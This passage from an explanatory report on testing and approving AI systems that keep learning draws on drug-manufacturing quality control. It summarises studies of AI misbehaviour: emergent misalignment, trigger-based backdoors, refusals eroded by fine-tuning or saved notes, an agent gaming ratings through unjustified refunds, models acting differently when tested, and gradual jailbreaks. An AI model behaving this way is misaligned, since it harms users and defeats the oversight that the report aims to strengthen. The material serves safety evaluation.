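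The weights may also contain personal information. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that used carefully chosen questions to recover long passages of training text from earlier models. They also report that the usual tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data often do little better than guessing. A user therefore cannot reliably check from outside that the developer removed her data from the model.

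Time limits on logs would be simpler if influence always faded. In the linear model with a 5% pull, a developer might delete training records after 19 days, when the direct influence has fallen to 1%. With feedback of 0.03, the same standard would require 48 days, and without the pull there would be no such date. This is another reason to use external memory first, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If the allergy stays in a note, the developer can delete the note on request and needs only a short record that it existed. Once the allergy has been used to train the shared weights, the developer may have to choose between keeping the evidence indefinitely and losing the ability to trace the allergy's effects.

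## Testing whether an old evaluation still covers a new lot

A developer can trace an error only after somebody notices it, so it also needs to test new lots for errors. It can't fully evaluate every lot if an evaluation takes two weeks and a lot lasts five hours, so it needs a faster way to check whether the last full evaluation still applies. Drug makers face a similar problem because some of their tests are slow and a production line makes tablets continuously.

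### How drug makers release what they have not fully tested

A drug's specification lists the tests that a batch must pass and the limits for each. Traditionally, a laboratory runs those tests on finished tablets. On a continuous line, the manufacturer can replace some of these tests with measurements during production, called real-time release testing. In one example from EMA, one instrument measures how evenly the active ingredient is spread through the powder, another weighs the tablets, and the two results together give their strength.

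The manufacturer has to name the standard test that each quick measurement replaces. It also needs a backup for when data are missing, such as while staff recalibrate a sensor. Some properties, such as the potency of a protein drug, have no quick test and still require a conventional laboratory test.

In the same example, the active ingredient flows into the tablet-making equipment as a wet slurry, so nobody isolates it as a separate product. The manufacturer must still write a specification for the ingredient, but doesn't have to test every batch against it. If the process meets set performance criteria, the manufacturer may treat the ingredient as material that "conforms to specification, if tested".

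The manufacturer then has to check that assumption by testing the ingredient at regular intervals, such as every fifth batch, and after events such as a change of supplier or starting material. In the example, purity and crystal form need only these occasional tests, but the manufacturer tests every batch of tablets for water content and how well they dissolve.

### A short test for every lot

An AI developer could divide its tests in the same way.

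| When | Drug line | Cooking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Every lot | Strength, water content, dissolving | A few thousand automated questions about allergies, dangerous requests and ordinary recipes |
| At intervals | Purity and crystal form | The full evaluation, with expert testers and long conversations |
| After certain events | New supplier or starting material | New base model, reward function, tool or source of training data, or a large measured change in behaviour |

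Software teams already do something like what the first row describes. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend running an evaluation pipeline after every change to the code, model or prompt. They regard a single passing run as weak evidence and a consistent record over several weeks as much stronger.

The short test should cover more than what the latest update was meant to teach, because an update can weaken safeguards that nobody meant to change, as in the CodeBot example. Even after an update about recipes, the test should include questions about dangerous requests.

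*Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing separately whether a model learned the new information, whether it remembers that information later, and whether its unrelated answers stayed the same. Of six selected experiments that taught models new facts, all passed the first test but none passed either of the others.

A short test can stand in for the full evaluation only if the two usually agree. The developer can check this by running both on a range of old checkpoints, including some known to be bad. Even then, the assumption that the short test predicts the full result has less support than it does for drugs. A chemist can explain why a reactor's temperature and flow rate determine the product's purity, but nobody has a comparable theory of why a model that passes 3,000 short questions would also behave well in a long conversation. A learning system may also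 get better at the short test without getting better at anything else.

Regular full evaluations can reveal such a divergence, but they do so late. They can also be hard to schedule. If the developer evaluated every fifth five-hour lot and each evaluation took two weeks, it would have 13 or 14 evaluations running at once.

### Non-inferiority to a reference version

The short test needs a standard for passing. Drug researchers often use a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. For AI, the reference version takes the place of the existing treatment.

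Let D be the new lot's true score minus the reference version's, and let ε be the largest acceptable loss. The test gives an estimate of D, written D̂, with a standard error σ. The lot passes if

D̂ − 1.645σ ≥ −ε.

With 1.645, a lot whose true loss exceeds the margin has at most about a 5% chance of passing. The developer has to show that the loss is small, so a lot with too little evidence fails.

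If the developer releases a lot unless the test finds a statistically significant loss beyond the margin, the test becomes easier to pass the less data the developer collects, because this rule reverses the sign in front of 1.645σ. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which a model has lost 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10. This rule releases the model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

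They also simulated a model with separate scores for 32 groups of cases, such as different languages or customers. One group's loss was slightly over the limit. With 512 cases per group, the model was released in 99.7% of trials under the rule based on finding significant harm, and in 2.6% under the non-inferiority test. Cursor describes its check on each Composer checkpoint as a search for significant regressions, which sounds more like the first rule, although its account gives no sample sizes or thresholds.

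Requiring a lot to pass in every group doesn't increase the chance of releasing a bad lot, because a lot that is bad in one group still has to pass that group's test. But it does make good lots more likely to fail. If a good lot has an 80% chance of passing in each of 32 independent groups, its chance of passing in all of them is less than 0.1%. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on a public dataset of digits, it kept the old model every time because there were too few test cases. Always keeping the old model is safe, but it prevents the developer from improving the product.

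The developer should run both versions on the same cases. This makes the comparison more precise, since a case that is hard for one version is often hard for the other. It also prevents a change in the cases from looking like a change in the system. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), a paper on adaptive medical devices, describes two products whose scores both rise from 0.6 to 0.8, one because the model improved and the other because it received easier cases.

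### How small losses add up

A non-inferiority margin allows a small loss. If the developer compares each lot only with the one before, the margin allows that loss again with every lot. Suppose the margin is 0.2 percentage points and a new lot begins every five hours. There are 144 lots in 30 days, so a system that began at 95% accuracy could lose 0.2 × 144 = 28.8 points and end the month at about 66%, even though every lot stayed within the margin.

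Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the same problem in diagnostic software. They simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing updates, and measured each model's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The margin for counting as nearly as good was 5 points on each measure.

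In the first simulation, each update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. The policy that compared each update with the last approved model accepted about nine updates over 200 rounds. Sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715, and specificity fell by a similar amount. Policies that compared each update with all previously approved models, and limited the errors across tests, kept both measures at about 0.78.

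Comparing every update with the original model also prevented most of the decline, but it can let a model get worse after it has improved. In a second simulation, the proposed models improved from about 70% on both measures and then alternately got worse and better. By then, the original model was such a low standard that the policy accepted many updates that were worse than the current model. It finished at 74.9%, compared with 79.9% for the policies that used every approved model as a reference.

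An AI developer with 144 lots a month may not want to keep running all its old versions. For a single score, it could compare each lot with only the original reference version and the best version approved since. The first comparison checks whether the result of the full evaluation still holds, and the second checks whether the lot has kept later improvements.

These policies work less well when the data distribution changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier error limits hold only if the distribution stays the same. In an earlier simulation by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of the models kept changing over time, and one of the careful policies approved bad updates that looked good when they were tested. It ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model would have had 77%.

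Feng and colleagues also concluded that their two careful policies could not limit errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance. They suggested that experts carry out a comprehensive review every couple of years and let the automatic policy approve changes in between. A system that updates every five hours would need such reviews much more often.

### How many cases a test needs

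Suppose 1% of the reference version's answers are harmful, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of cases needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The test needs about 6,100 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise while keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

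| Rate for the reference version | Rate to detect | Cases per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 6,100 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 128,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 |

If the developer has already measured the reference version's rate very precisely, it needs only about 2,800 cases from the new lot to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%. That number is no longer enough if the questions change, because the developer must then test the reference version on the new questions too.

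For very rare harms, the developer may see no failures in testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A developer that finds no failures in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million cases without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the kinds of request in the test.

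The 0.2-point margin from the bio-creep example requires a large test. If two equally good versions give different answers in 5% of cases, the developer needs up to 77,000 shared cases to show that the new one is within 0.2 points. A 1-point margin needs about 3,100, but a larger margin is safe only if the developer always measures from a fixed reference.

Grading the answers may cost more than generating them. Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement* that two versions get the same score when they give the same answer, so a person needs to grade only the cases where they differ. In the 3,100-case example, that would be about 155 cases. If the rate of disagreement is below the margin, the developer doesn't need to grade anything.

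In Balachandran's tests, 56% of the checks on harmless updates needed no grading. When grading was necessary, the median check used 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a method that graded every case. Most of the tests used simple classifiers, and the language models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee also excludes open-ended text scored by a judge, so it would cover a multiple-choice question about almond flour but not a whole recipe.

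### Errors that build up over repeated tests

A test with a 5% error rate will pass one in 20 lots that are exactly at the limit. If a developer tested 144 such lots in a month, it would release about seven of them, and the chance of releasing at least one would be 99.9%. If good lots each had an 80% chance of passing, the developer would also reject about 29 out of 144.

One remedy is an error budget, in which the developer chooses a total chance of ever passing a bad lot, such as 5%, and gives each test a share of it. If the number of lots has no limit, the shares have to shrink. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give test number k a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the available budget. These fractions never add up to more than 1, however many tests there are.

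The cost grows slowly. Suppose the developer wants to show that the failure rate is below 2%, and sees no failures. A single test at the 5% level needs 149 clean cases. With the shrinking budget, later tests need more:

| Lot | Allowed chance of a false pass | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 173 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 401 |
| 144 | 0.00015% | 665 |

A developer that starts a new budget after each monthly full evaluation could instead divide the 5% equally among 144 lots. Each lot would then need about 395 clean cases.

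Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI agents that analyse data. The first decided whether a new version of a drug delivers the same amount of medicine to the body as the original, and was supposed to approve a drug wrongly in at most 5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed changes to the agent over ten rounds, and the researchers ran the whole experiment 20 times. Without the method, the error rate reached 9.8% for this agent and 18.3% for the second, which decided whether to launch features in a shopping app. With the method, neither agent exceeded 4.5%. The agents also kept 82% and 96% of the ability to detect true effects that they would have had with ideally chosen updates.

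Errors can also build up within a single test. A developer may check the results every few minutes and stop as soon as the lot passes, which gives a bad lot many chances to pass. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated a test meant to have a 5% error rate. When they recalculated the result after every five cases, the test passed 33% of updates whose error was exactly at the limit.

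An anytime-valid test allows the developer to check the results as often as it likes. One such test uses a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the failure rate must be below 2% and the developer hopes to show that it is about 1%. The developer multiplies the score by 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, after each success and by 0.01/0.02, or 0.5, after each failure. If the true failure rate is 2% or more, the score has no tendency to rise, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore approve the lot the first time the score reaches 20, which takes 296 cases if there are no failures.

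Usama and Qadir average several such scores, each based on a different hoped-for failure rate, so that the test works well whether failures are absent or merely rare. Their version needs 172 clean cases to pass an update, compared with 149 for a test that allows a single look. In their simulation, it wrongly passed 3.3% of updates whose failure rate was at the limit.

### Test questions that leak into the system

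If the developer tests a live service that learns from its users, the test questions enter the same logs as ordinary conversations, and the next lot may be trained on them. The developer can prevent this by marking test conversations and excluding them from training. It can then check the training records described earlier to confirm that none were used.

Reusing a test can make it less reliable even when its questions stay out of the training data, because the results influence which updates the developer keeps. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the limit allowed. Testing them all on the same 2,048 cases and releasing any that passed led the developer to release a bad model in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the permitted error among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%.

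That correction works for candidates chosen before the test, but correcting is much harder when each result affects the next candidate. Sun and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a version would always pass the reused test because it copies a safe system's decisions on every stored question, yet it makes the wrong decision everywhere else.

Usama and Qadir calculate how strict a reused test would have to be. If the developer proposes one candidate at a time and accepts or rejects it, the number of possible sequences of decisions doubles with each test. By the 20th test, the allowed error has to be about a million times smaller, on top of the reduction from the shrinking budget.

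Using new questions for each test is simpler. The developer can take a fresh sample of user requests each time, subject to its privacy rules, or write software that generates new questions. It needs to keep the reference version runnable, with its full manifest and preferably the same type of hardware, so that both versions can answer the new questions. A small fixed set of questions is still useful for spotting sudden changes, but a passing score on it becomes weaker evidence each time the developer uses the set to choose an update.

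### Measuring how far the system has moved

A developer could also measure the distance between the current system and the reference version, and start a full evaluation early if that distance exceeds a threshold. Counting updates is the easiest measure, but a poor one. Zhao and colleagues tested 24 update schedules on a model with about 760 million parameters that updates itself while reading. The schedules had the same number of updates but in different parts of the model, and accuracy on one task ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%.

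Measuring how far the weights have moved is not reliable either. Suppose a billion weights each change by one millionth, and each weight affects the score of a particular answer with a slope of either 0.001 or −0.001. If the changes are in random directions, their effects nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.00003. If they all raise the score, it moves by 1, which is enough to increase the chance of choosing that answer over another from 50% to 73%. The weights have moved the same distance in both cases. Training favors changes whose effects add up, so a small movement can have a large effect.

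Usama and Qadir measured such effects in open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. They trained models for a narrow purpose and counted how many of their other answers changed. One update taught Qwen2.5-7B to file science and technology news under "Business", but also changed 21.8% of the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions. "Business" had always been option C in the training examples, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C, and more than four-fifths of the unrelated changes were to that option.

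Keeping the weights close to their old values did not stop unrelated answers from changing. Updates with a penalty for moving the weights still changed at least 6.5% of unrelated answers. Retraining all the weights with the smallest steps the researchers tried changed between 6.1% and 22.7%.

Accuracy scores can miss such changes too. A medical update changed 9.9% of Qwen's answers on other subjects, but Qwen's accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 points because the new correct answers roughly offset the new errors. The average would not help a user who relied on an answer that became wrong.

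Comparing outputs works better. If the reference version gives each option x the probability p₀(x) and the new version gives it p₁(x), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ p₀(x) log[p₀(x)/p₁(x)].

KL divergence is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. Across 256 updated models, the average KL divergence on unrelated questions had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of answers that changed. The developer can calculate the divergence without knowing the right answers.

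The same study shows why some answers change so easily. The model's choice can change only if the divergence is at least g²/2, where g is the gap between the probabilities of its top two options. That minimum is 0.32 when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, but only 0.0002 when they are 51% and 49%, so a tiny shift may be enough to change the answer.

The threshold has to allow for ordinary noise. Processing the same questions in different batches changed 0.7% of Qwen's answers and about 1% of Llama's. A developer can measure this noise on the reference version, then test a range of past updates to find the threshold that best separates small changes from large ones. Usama and Qadir used the g²/2 rule to estimate in advance how many answers could change. Of the 99 updates with an estimate below 10%, 93 changed fewer than 5% of unrelated answers. The other six changed more, so a low estimate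 can't replace the short test.

The developer should measure the new lot's distance from the reference version, not just from the previous lot, for the same reason as with accuracy. After four successive updates, Qwen gave different answers to 19.0% of the questions that no update was meant to affect, and Llama to 41.1%. These shares fell to 4.3% and 5.8% when the researchers also trained each new version to match the previous one's choices on ordinary questions.

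These measures are much less useful for open-ended chat. Changing only the batches altered the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update in the study could pass the test. A developer of a cooking assistant might therefore measure distance on questions with short answers, such as whether a given recipe contains nuts, and check whole recipes separately.

A large distance doesn't necessarily mean harm, and a familiar kind of change can be worse than it looks. Balachandran compared several ways of reducing the resources classifiers need to run. Storing the weights in fewer bits had almost no effect on accuracy, but simplifying the weights in another way reduced it by a median of 14 points. Distance can help identify systems that need closer review, but someone still has to grade the answers to find out whether performance has dropped.

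An average can also hide a rare but serious change. If an update makes the assistant give dangerous instructions in response to one request in 10,000 and affects no other responses, the average divergence will hardly change. The developer has to test that request directly.

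## Evaluating the learning process instead of one snapshot

A lot test finds only the faults that its questions cover, and nobody can run one for each of a million users' memories. The alternative is to approve the process that produces the versions, including the learning method, the experience the system may learn from, and the checks on both. The approval would then cover each new version, which makes sense only if the process reliably gives safe results.

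### How drug makers validate a process

The FDA's 2011 guidance defines process validation as collecting data that give "scientific evidence that a process is capable of consistently delivering quality product". Traditionally, the manufacturer makes a fixed number of batches and checks that they all meet the specification. Under continuous process verification, instruments monitor production continuously, and every batch adds to the evidence that the process still works.

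Both methods allow the process to change. A process is in a state of control if its settings and measurements vary only within ranges that give acceptable output. EMA still expects manufacturers to notice drift within those ranges and find its cause, such as worn equipment or ageing materials.

The European Medicines Agency's related guideline, *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development*, covers how to set the ranges. It introduces the design space, which is the set of combinations of material properties and process settings that a manufacturer has shown to give a good product. Moving within the design space does not count as a change, but moving outside it does and normally requires regulatory approval. Testing each setting separately is not enough to establish a design space, because settings can interact.

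A design space for the cooking assistant might limit the number of updates a day, the share of feedback from any one user, and the number of saved notes. Even if the assistant worked well with 50 notes and with a new shopping tool separately, the developer would still have to test the two together.

Time is also one of the limits, because longer runs can reveal faults that shorter ones do not. EMA therefore regards a run shorter than the longest validated one as generally safe, but requires new evidence for a longer run. In one example, a production line can run for up to several months. The manufacturer validated it with a fixed number of batches, all from a single start-up and shutdown. After approval, it lengthened the runs and used the data from each longer batch to support that batch's validation. Similarly, studying a learning system for 200 updates gives a developer evidence for approving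 200 updates, but not 2,000.

Each update to a learning system changes the model that the next update starts from, whereas a tablet production line is almost unchanged after making a tablet.

### Following the trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a way to study such a process. After each turn, an update rule U combines the system's internal state z, described earlier, with the input x, the output y and the feedback r to produce the next state, z′ = U(z, x, y, r). For example, if the cooking assistant answers a request for a cake with an almond recipe and the user replies that she is allergic to almonds, the new state includes a note about the allergy.

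The full state is too large to evaluate directly, and evaluators could not compare it between systems. They can instead measure a behavioural profile, b, which summarises the system's capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing dangerous requests). Psychologists similarly use personality traits to describe a person, since they cannot list everything that has happened to them. The profile leaves out the tools the system can use and individual facts, such as a customer's bill, so it cannot predict every answer.

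A system's trajectory is the path its profile takes over time. A test before release measures only the trajectory's starting point. After release, copies of the system follow different trajectories because they interact with different users, and each copy's answers influence what its users ask next.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to learn which profiles a system could reach and how likely each one is. For this they propose a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a controlled environment in which the system learns as it would after release:

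1. Evaluators start several copies of the system and give each a long series of sessions.
2. The inputs come from a script, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system itself as it chooses its next task.
3. The feedback comes from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections, and each copy learns from it.
4. At regular intervals, the software pauses the learning and runs tests of capability and safety.

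The pauses keep the system from learning from the tests, but it might still recognise that it is in a sandbox and behave differently there.

The sandbox also produces training data for a predictive monitor. Each run gives many examples of a state, the experiences that followed and the profile evaluators later measured. A model trained on these examples could forecast an 8% chance that a user's assistant will fall below its safety limit within the next 50 sessions. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that about 8% of the assistants given this forecast fall below the limit in that time. Drug makers use process models for similar predictions, and EMA expects them to monitor these models and sometimes rebuild them when the process changes. A monitor trained on one base model would probably need rebuilding for the next.

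The paper is a proposal and reports no sandbox results. Other researchers have in effect run small sandboxes by letting models learn, stopping the learning, and testing the models' safety.

### What learning does to safety behaviour

The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces bad behaviour in unrelated settings. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions, most of them unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. It sometimes recommended violence or claimed that AI should enslave humans.

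Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. The researchers suspect that the model learned something from the apparent intent behind the answers. A rule that approved "training on coding examples" would not distinguish between these cases.

Betley and colleagues also tested another model every ten steps during training. After about 40 steps, its misalignment began to diverge from that of models trained on secure code. The model was still getting better at the task at that point, so stopping training early would not have been a simple solution.

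Learning from harmless material can weaken safety as well. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary instructions, coding exercises, maths problems and medical questions, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B originally answered 0.7% of harmful requests. After a short training run on 1,600 general instructions or coding exercises, it answered between 34% and 59%. After maths or medical training, it answered no more than 1.4%.

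The results also varied with the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. Versions with the same model, data and training recipe differed by up to 26 points, although the median difference was 5. For four of the 40 combinations of model and data, some versions crossed the 10-point threshold and others did not, depending on the seed.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, the same collection of maths problems, substantially weakened the safety of Llama-3.1-8B, which had kept its refusals in the other study. Differences in the training settings or safety tests may explain the conflicting results. An approval would have to specify the settings and the tests, because the model and dataset alone do not determine the result.

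Agents can become less safe without any change to their weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studied a coding agent that summarises its past work and consults the summaries later. After three rounds of fixing software, its refusal rate for requests to write risky code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the rate only to 66.9%. In another experiment, software rearranged an agent's workflow to improve its coding. The new workflow, which generated three answers and combined them, looked harmless, but the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

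*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless experience alone could cause such a decline. Seven models saved notes from ordinary web and household tasks and then received harmful tasks. All seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than before. On one set of web tasks, the share that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23%.

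A longer prompt can itself change a model's behaviour, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful tasks with the notes and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the notes accounted for the difference. Notes from completed tasks mostly describe how to act and rarely when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals helped, but it also led the agents to refuse harmless tasks.

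Some of the increase came from greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined the household tasks that had become unsafe and found that in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the model, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly, where it had previously failed at the harmful task by accident. The models in these studies are also older than the best ones now in use, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

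### Gradual and sudden changes

A monitor can forecast a steady decline more easily than a sudden one, and Shao and colleagues found both. One model trained itself by inventing and solving coding problems, and its safety score, measured every 10 steps for 200 steps, fell gradually. A simulated customer-service agent with a memory showed no deterioration for 50 rounds, then collapsed at round 60. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. The experiment was small, with only ten test questions at each check, but a developer that approved the agent after 50 clean rounds would have been wrong by round 60.

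The goblin habit mentioned earlier is a commercial example of gradual change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose 175% after the company released GPT-5.1. Investigators traced the habit to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets they audited, this reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other answers.

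The developers applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The model's own answers then entered later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and also tended to mention goblins. The company had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding agent's prompt.

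The habit was mostly harmless, and each model was a separate release, not a system learning continuously. But the habit spread through several versions of a closely monitored product, and no failing evaluation or unusual training metric revealed it. Users and employees noticed it because "goblin" is an odd word, but they might have taken much longer to notice a slight increase in bad medical advice.

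### Whether a monitor could see it coming

Some evidence suggests that internal measurements can help. Cao and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal activity, then applied it to fine-tuned versions of the model. At the end of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, however, the activity for harmful requests had started to resemble that for harmless ones, and this shift was larger in models whose refusals had fallen more.

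In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, most of the shift had happened by training step 25 of 200, when harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. A developer could measure the shift without generating or grading any answers. The measurement ranks versions of one model but does not give a safety score that is comparable across models. The study also did not cover reinforcement learning, the method behind Cursor's updates.

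In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. Both studies predict the effect of a short, known course of training, whereas a monitor for a deployed assistant would also have to predict what the assistant's users will do.

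### Why a sandbox cannot rule out trouble

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles from the mathematics of dynamical systems, the study of how things change step by step under fixed rules. One is sensitivity to small differences. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference δ₀ grows roughly as

δₙ ≈ δ₀e^(λn),

where n is the number of steps and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Weather is the familiar example. Suppose the difference between two copies of an assistant doubles with each update. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only ten updates, or about two days at one update every five hours. Adding randomness does not necessarily remove the problem, because random systems can amplify small differences too.

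The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states towards which it settles from different starting points. As an illustration, let x be the share of unreasonable refund requests that a customer-service agent grants, and suppose that it changes each round by

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + xₙ(1 − xₙ)(xₙ − 0.3).

Refunds become rarer when the refund rate is below 30% and more common when it is above 30%. An agent that starts at 25% is below 3% after 15 rounds, while one that starts at 35% is above 99%. If every sandbox run starts at 25% or less, evaluators will see only agents that improve. Saved notes could cause something similar in a real system, because the agent retrieves them, acts on them and then saves more notes like them. Users can strengthen the habit by rewarding it or weaken it by complaining.

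It is unclear how common either problem is. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule in one case of emergent misalignment to look for other end states. They found no strong runs that were better aligned and fit the training data equally well. This is weak evidence against other end states in that case, since a schedule they didn't try might have led to one.

One run that ends badly proves that a bad outcome is possible, and two nearly identical runs that end far apart are good evidence that the outcome is sensitive to small differences. Proving that neither can happen would require knowing about every possible state and series of experiences, so evaluators can at best estimate an upper limit on the probability. If 300 independent runs produce no bad outcome, the same calculation as for test questions gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such runs end badly. Among a million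 users with separate memories, that could still be up to about 10,000 people. The estimate also assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones.

Adversarial users deliberately break that assumption. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a model's refusals. The attacker can search for the one sequence in a million that works, and the damage may last after the conversation ends. Some misbehaviour also appears only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a request contained a trigger, such as a specific word, so a sandbox test without the trigger would miss the misalignment.

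### Making the learning easier to predict

Developers can choose learning methods that avoid some of these problems. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive update rules, which bring two states closer together when both receive the same experience. The linear model from the discussion of tracing is contractive without feedback, because each update pulls the weights 5% of the way back toward the reference version. If no single update adds more than u, the weights stay within u/0.05 = 20u of the reference, however long the system runs. This gives them a range with a proven limit, similar to those used in drug manufacturing.

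The limit disappears if feedback from users is strong enough to cancel the pull, so the developer would also have to measure that feedback. Contraction makes a system predictable, but it doesn't make it safe. Two copies that learn from the same harmful material will behave badly in similar ways, and the earlier experiments showed that a small difference in weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

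Another proposal, gated adaptation, stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable. The cooking assistant, for example, might save up to 50 notes and then stop learning until someone reviews them. This would reduce slow drift but help less against sudden changes. The refund agent collapsed because of one incident, which could as easily have happened in round 5 as in round 55.

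Limiting what a system learns from is also harder than it sounds. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned, although a person checking the data would have seen only harmless numbers.

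Developers can restrict the updates themselves. *RefusalGuard* preserves the internal structure involved in refusals during fine-tuning, and in its tests models stayed much safer than with ordinary fine-tuning and still learned the maths. A system whose goal is to seek novelty will explore more widely and be harder to predict, while one whose goal is to avoid surprises may be steadier but get stuck in a bad habit. Developers could also add circuit breakers that pause learning when forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that all of these measures are voluntary.

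### Objections to evaluating trajectories

The paper answers five objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| No general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple attractors | Only experiments can settle this |
| Users already build new kinds of agent that nobody can test in advance | Those agents learn too, so studying their trajectories is part of the answer |
| Output filters and similar monitors are enough | They may miss new capabilities or detect them too late |
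| Evaluators already fine-tune and attack models to see what they could become | They do not use information from deployment to predict where a system is going |
| Evaluators should use the methods of traditional online learning | Those methods test after every step, which is infeasible for a general system that learns separately from each user |

The reply about chaos doesn't settle whether developers should release such systems at all if the experiments go badly, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the link to regulation for later work. The objection about existing fine-tuning tests has some merit, since most of the evidence on weight changes comes from such tests. But a single fine-tuning run would not have shown how the refund agent's ratings changed its later decisions.

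### When an approved process is good enough

When all users share the same weights, approving the training process should not replace testing the resulting model, because the developer can test each checkpoint before release. The differences between random seeds also show that the same process can produce one model that keeps its refusals and another that loses them. A drug maker whose batches varied that much would not have a validated process. Process approval can still justify using a short test for each checkpoint between full evaluations, provided that the data, reward and number of updates stay within the ranges studied.

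The case for process approval is stronger for personal memories, because nobody can test them all. Suppose an evaluator tests the cooking assistant with 3,000 simulated users, lets it save up to 50 notes for each, and finds no serious failures. An assistant with 30 notes could then count as the approved version, even though nobody had tested those particular notes. The approval would no longer apply if the assistant saved a 51st note, gained a new tool or began learning from a source that the sandbox did not include. The developer would also have to check a sample of real assistants, in case they develop differently from the simulated ones.

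Even after 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 people in a million. That may be acceptable for giving a wrong cooking time, but not for forgetting a nut allergy. For failures this serious, the developer should keep the safeguard outside the part that learns. It could store the allergy in a fixed profile and use a separate filter to check every recipe against it. The filter wouldn't change as the assistant learned, so an earlier test of it could still apply.

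## Diverting, holding back and recalling bad updates

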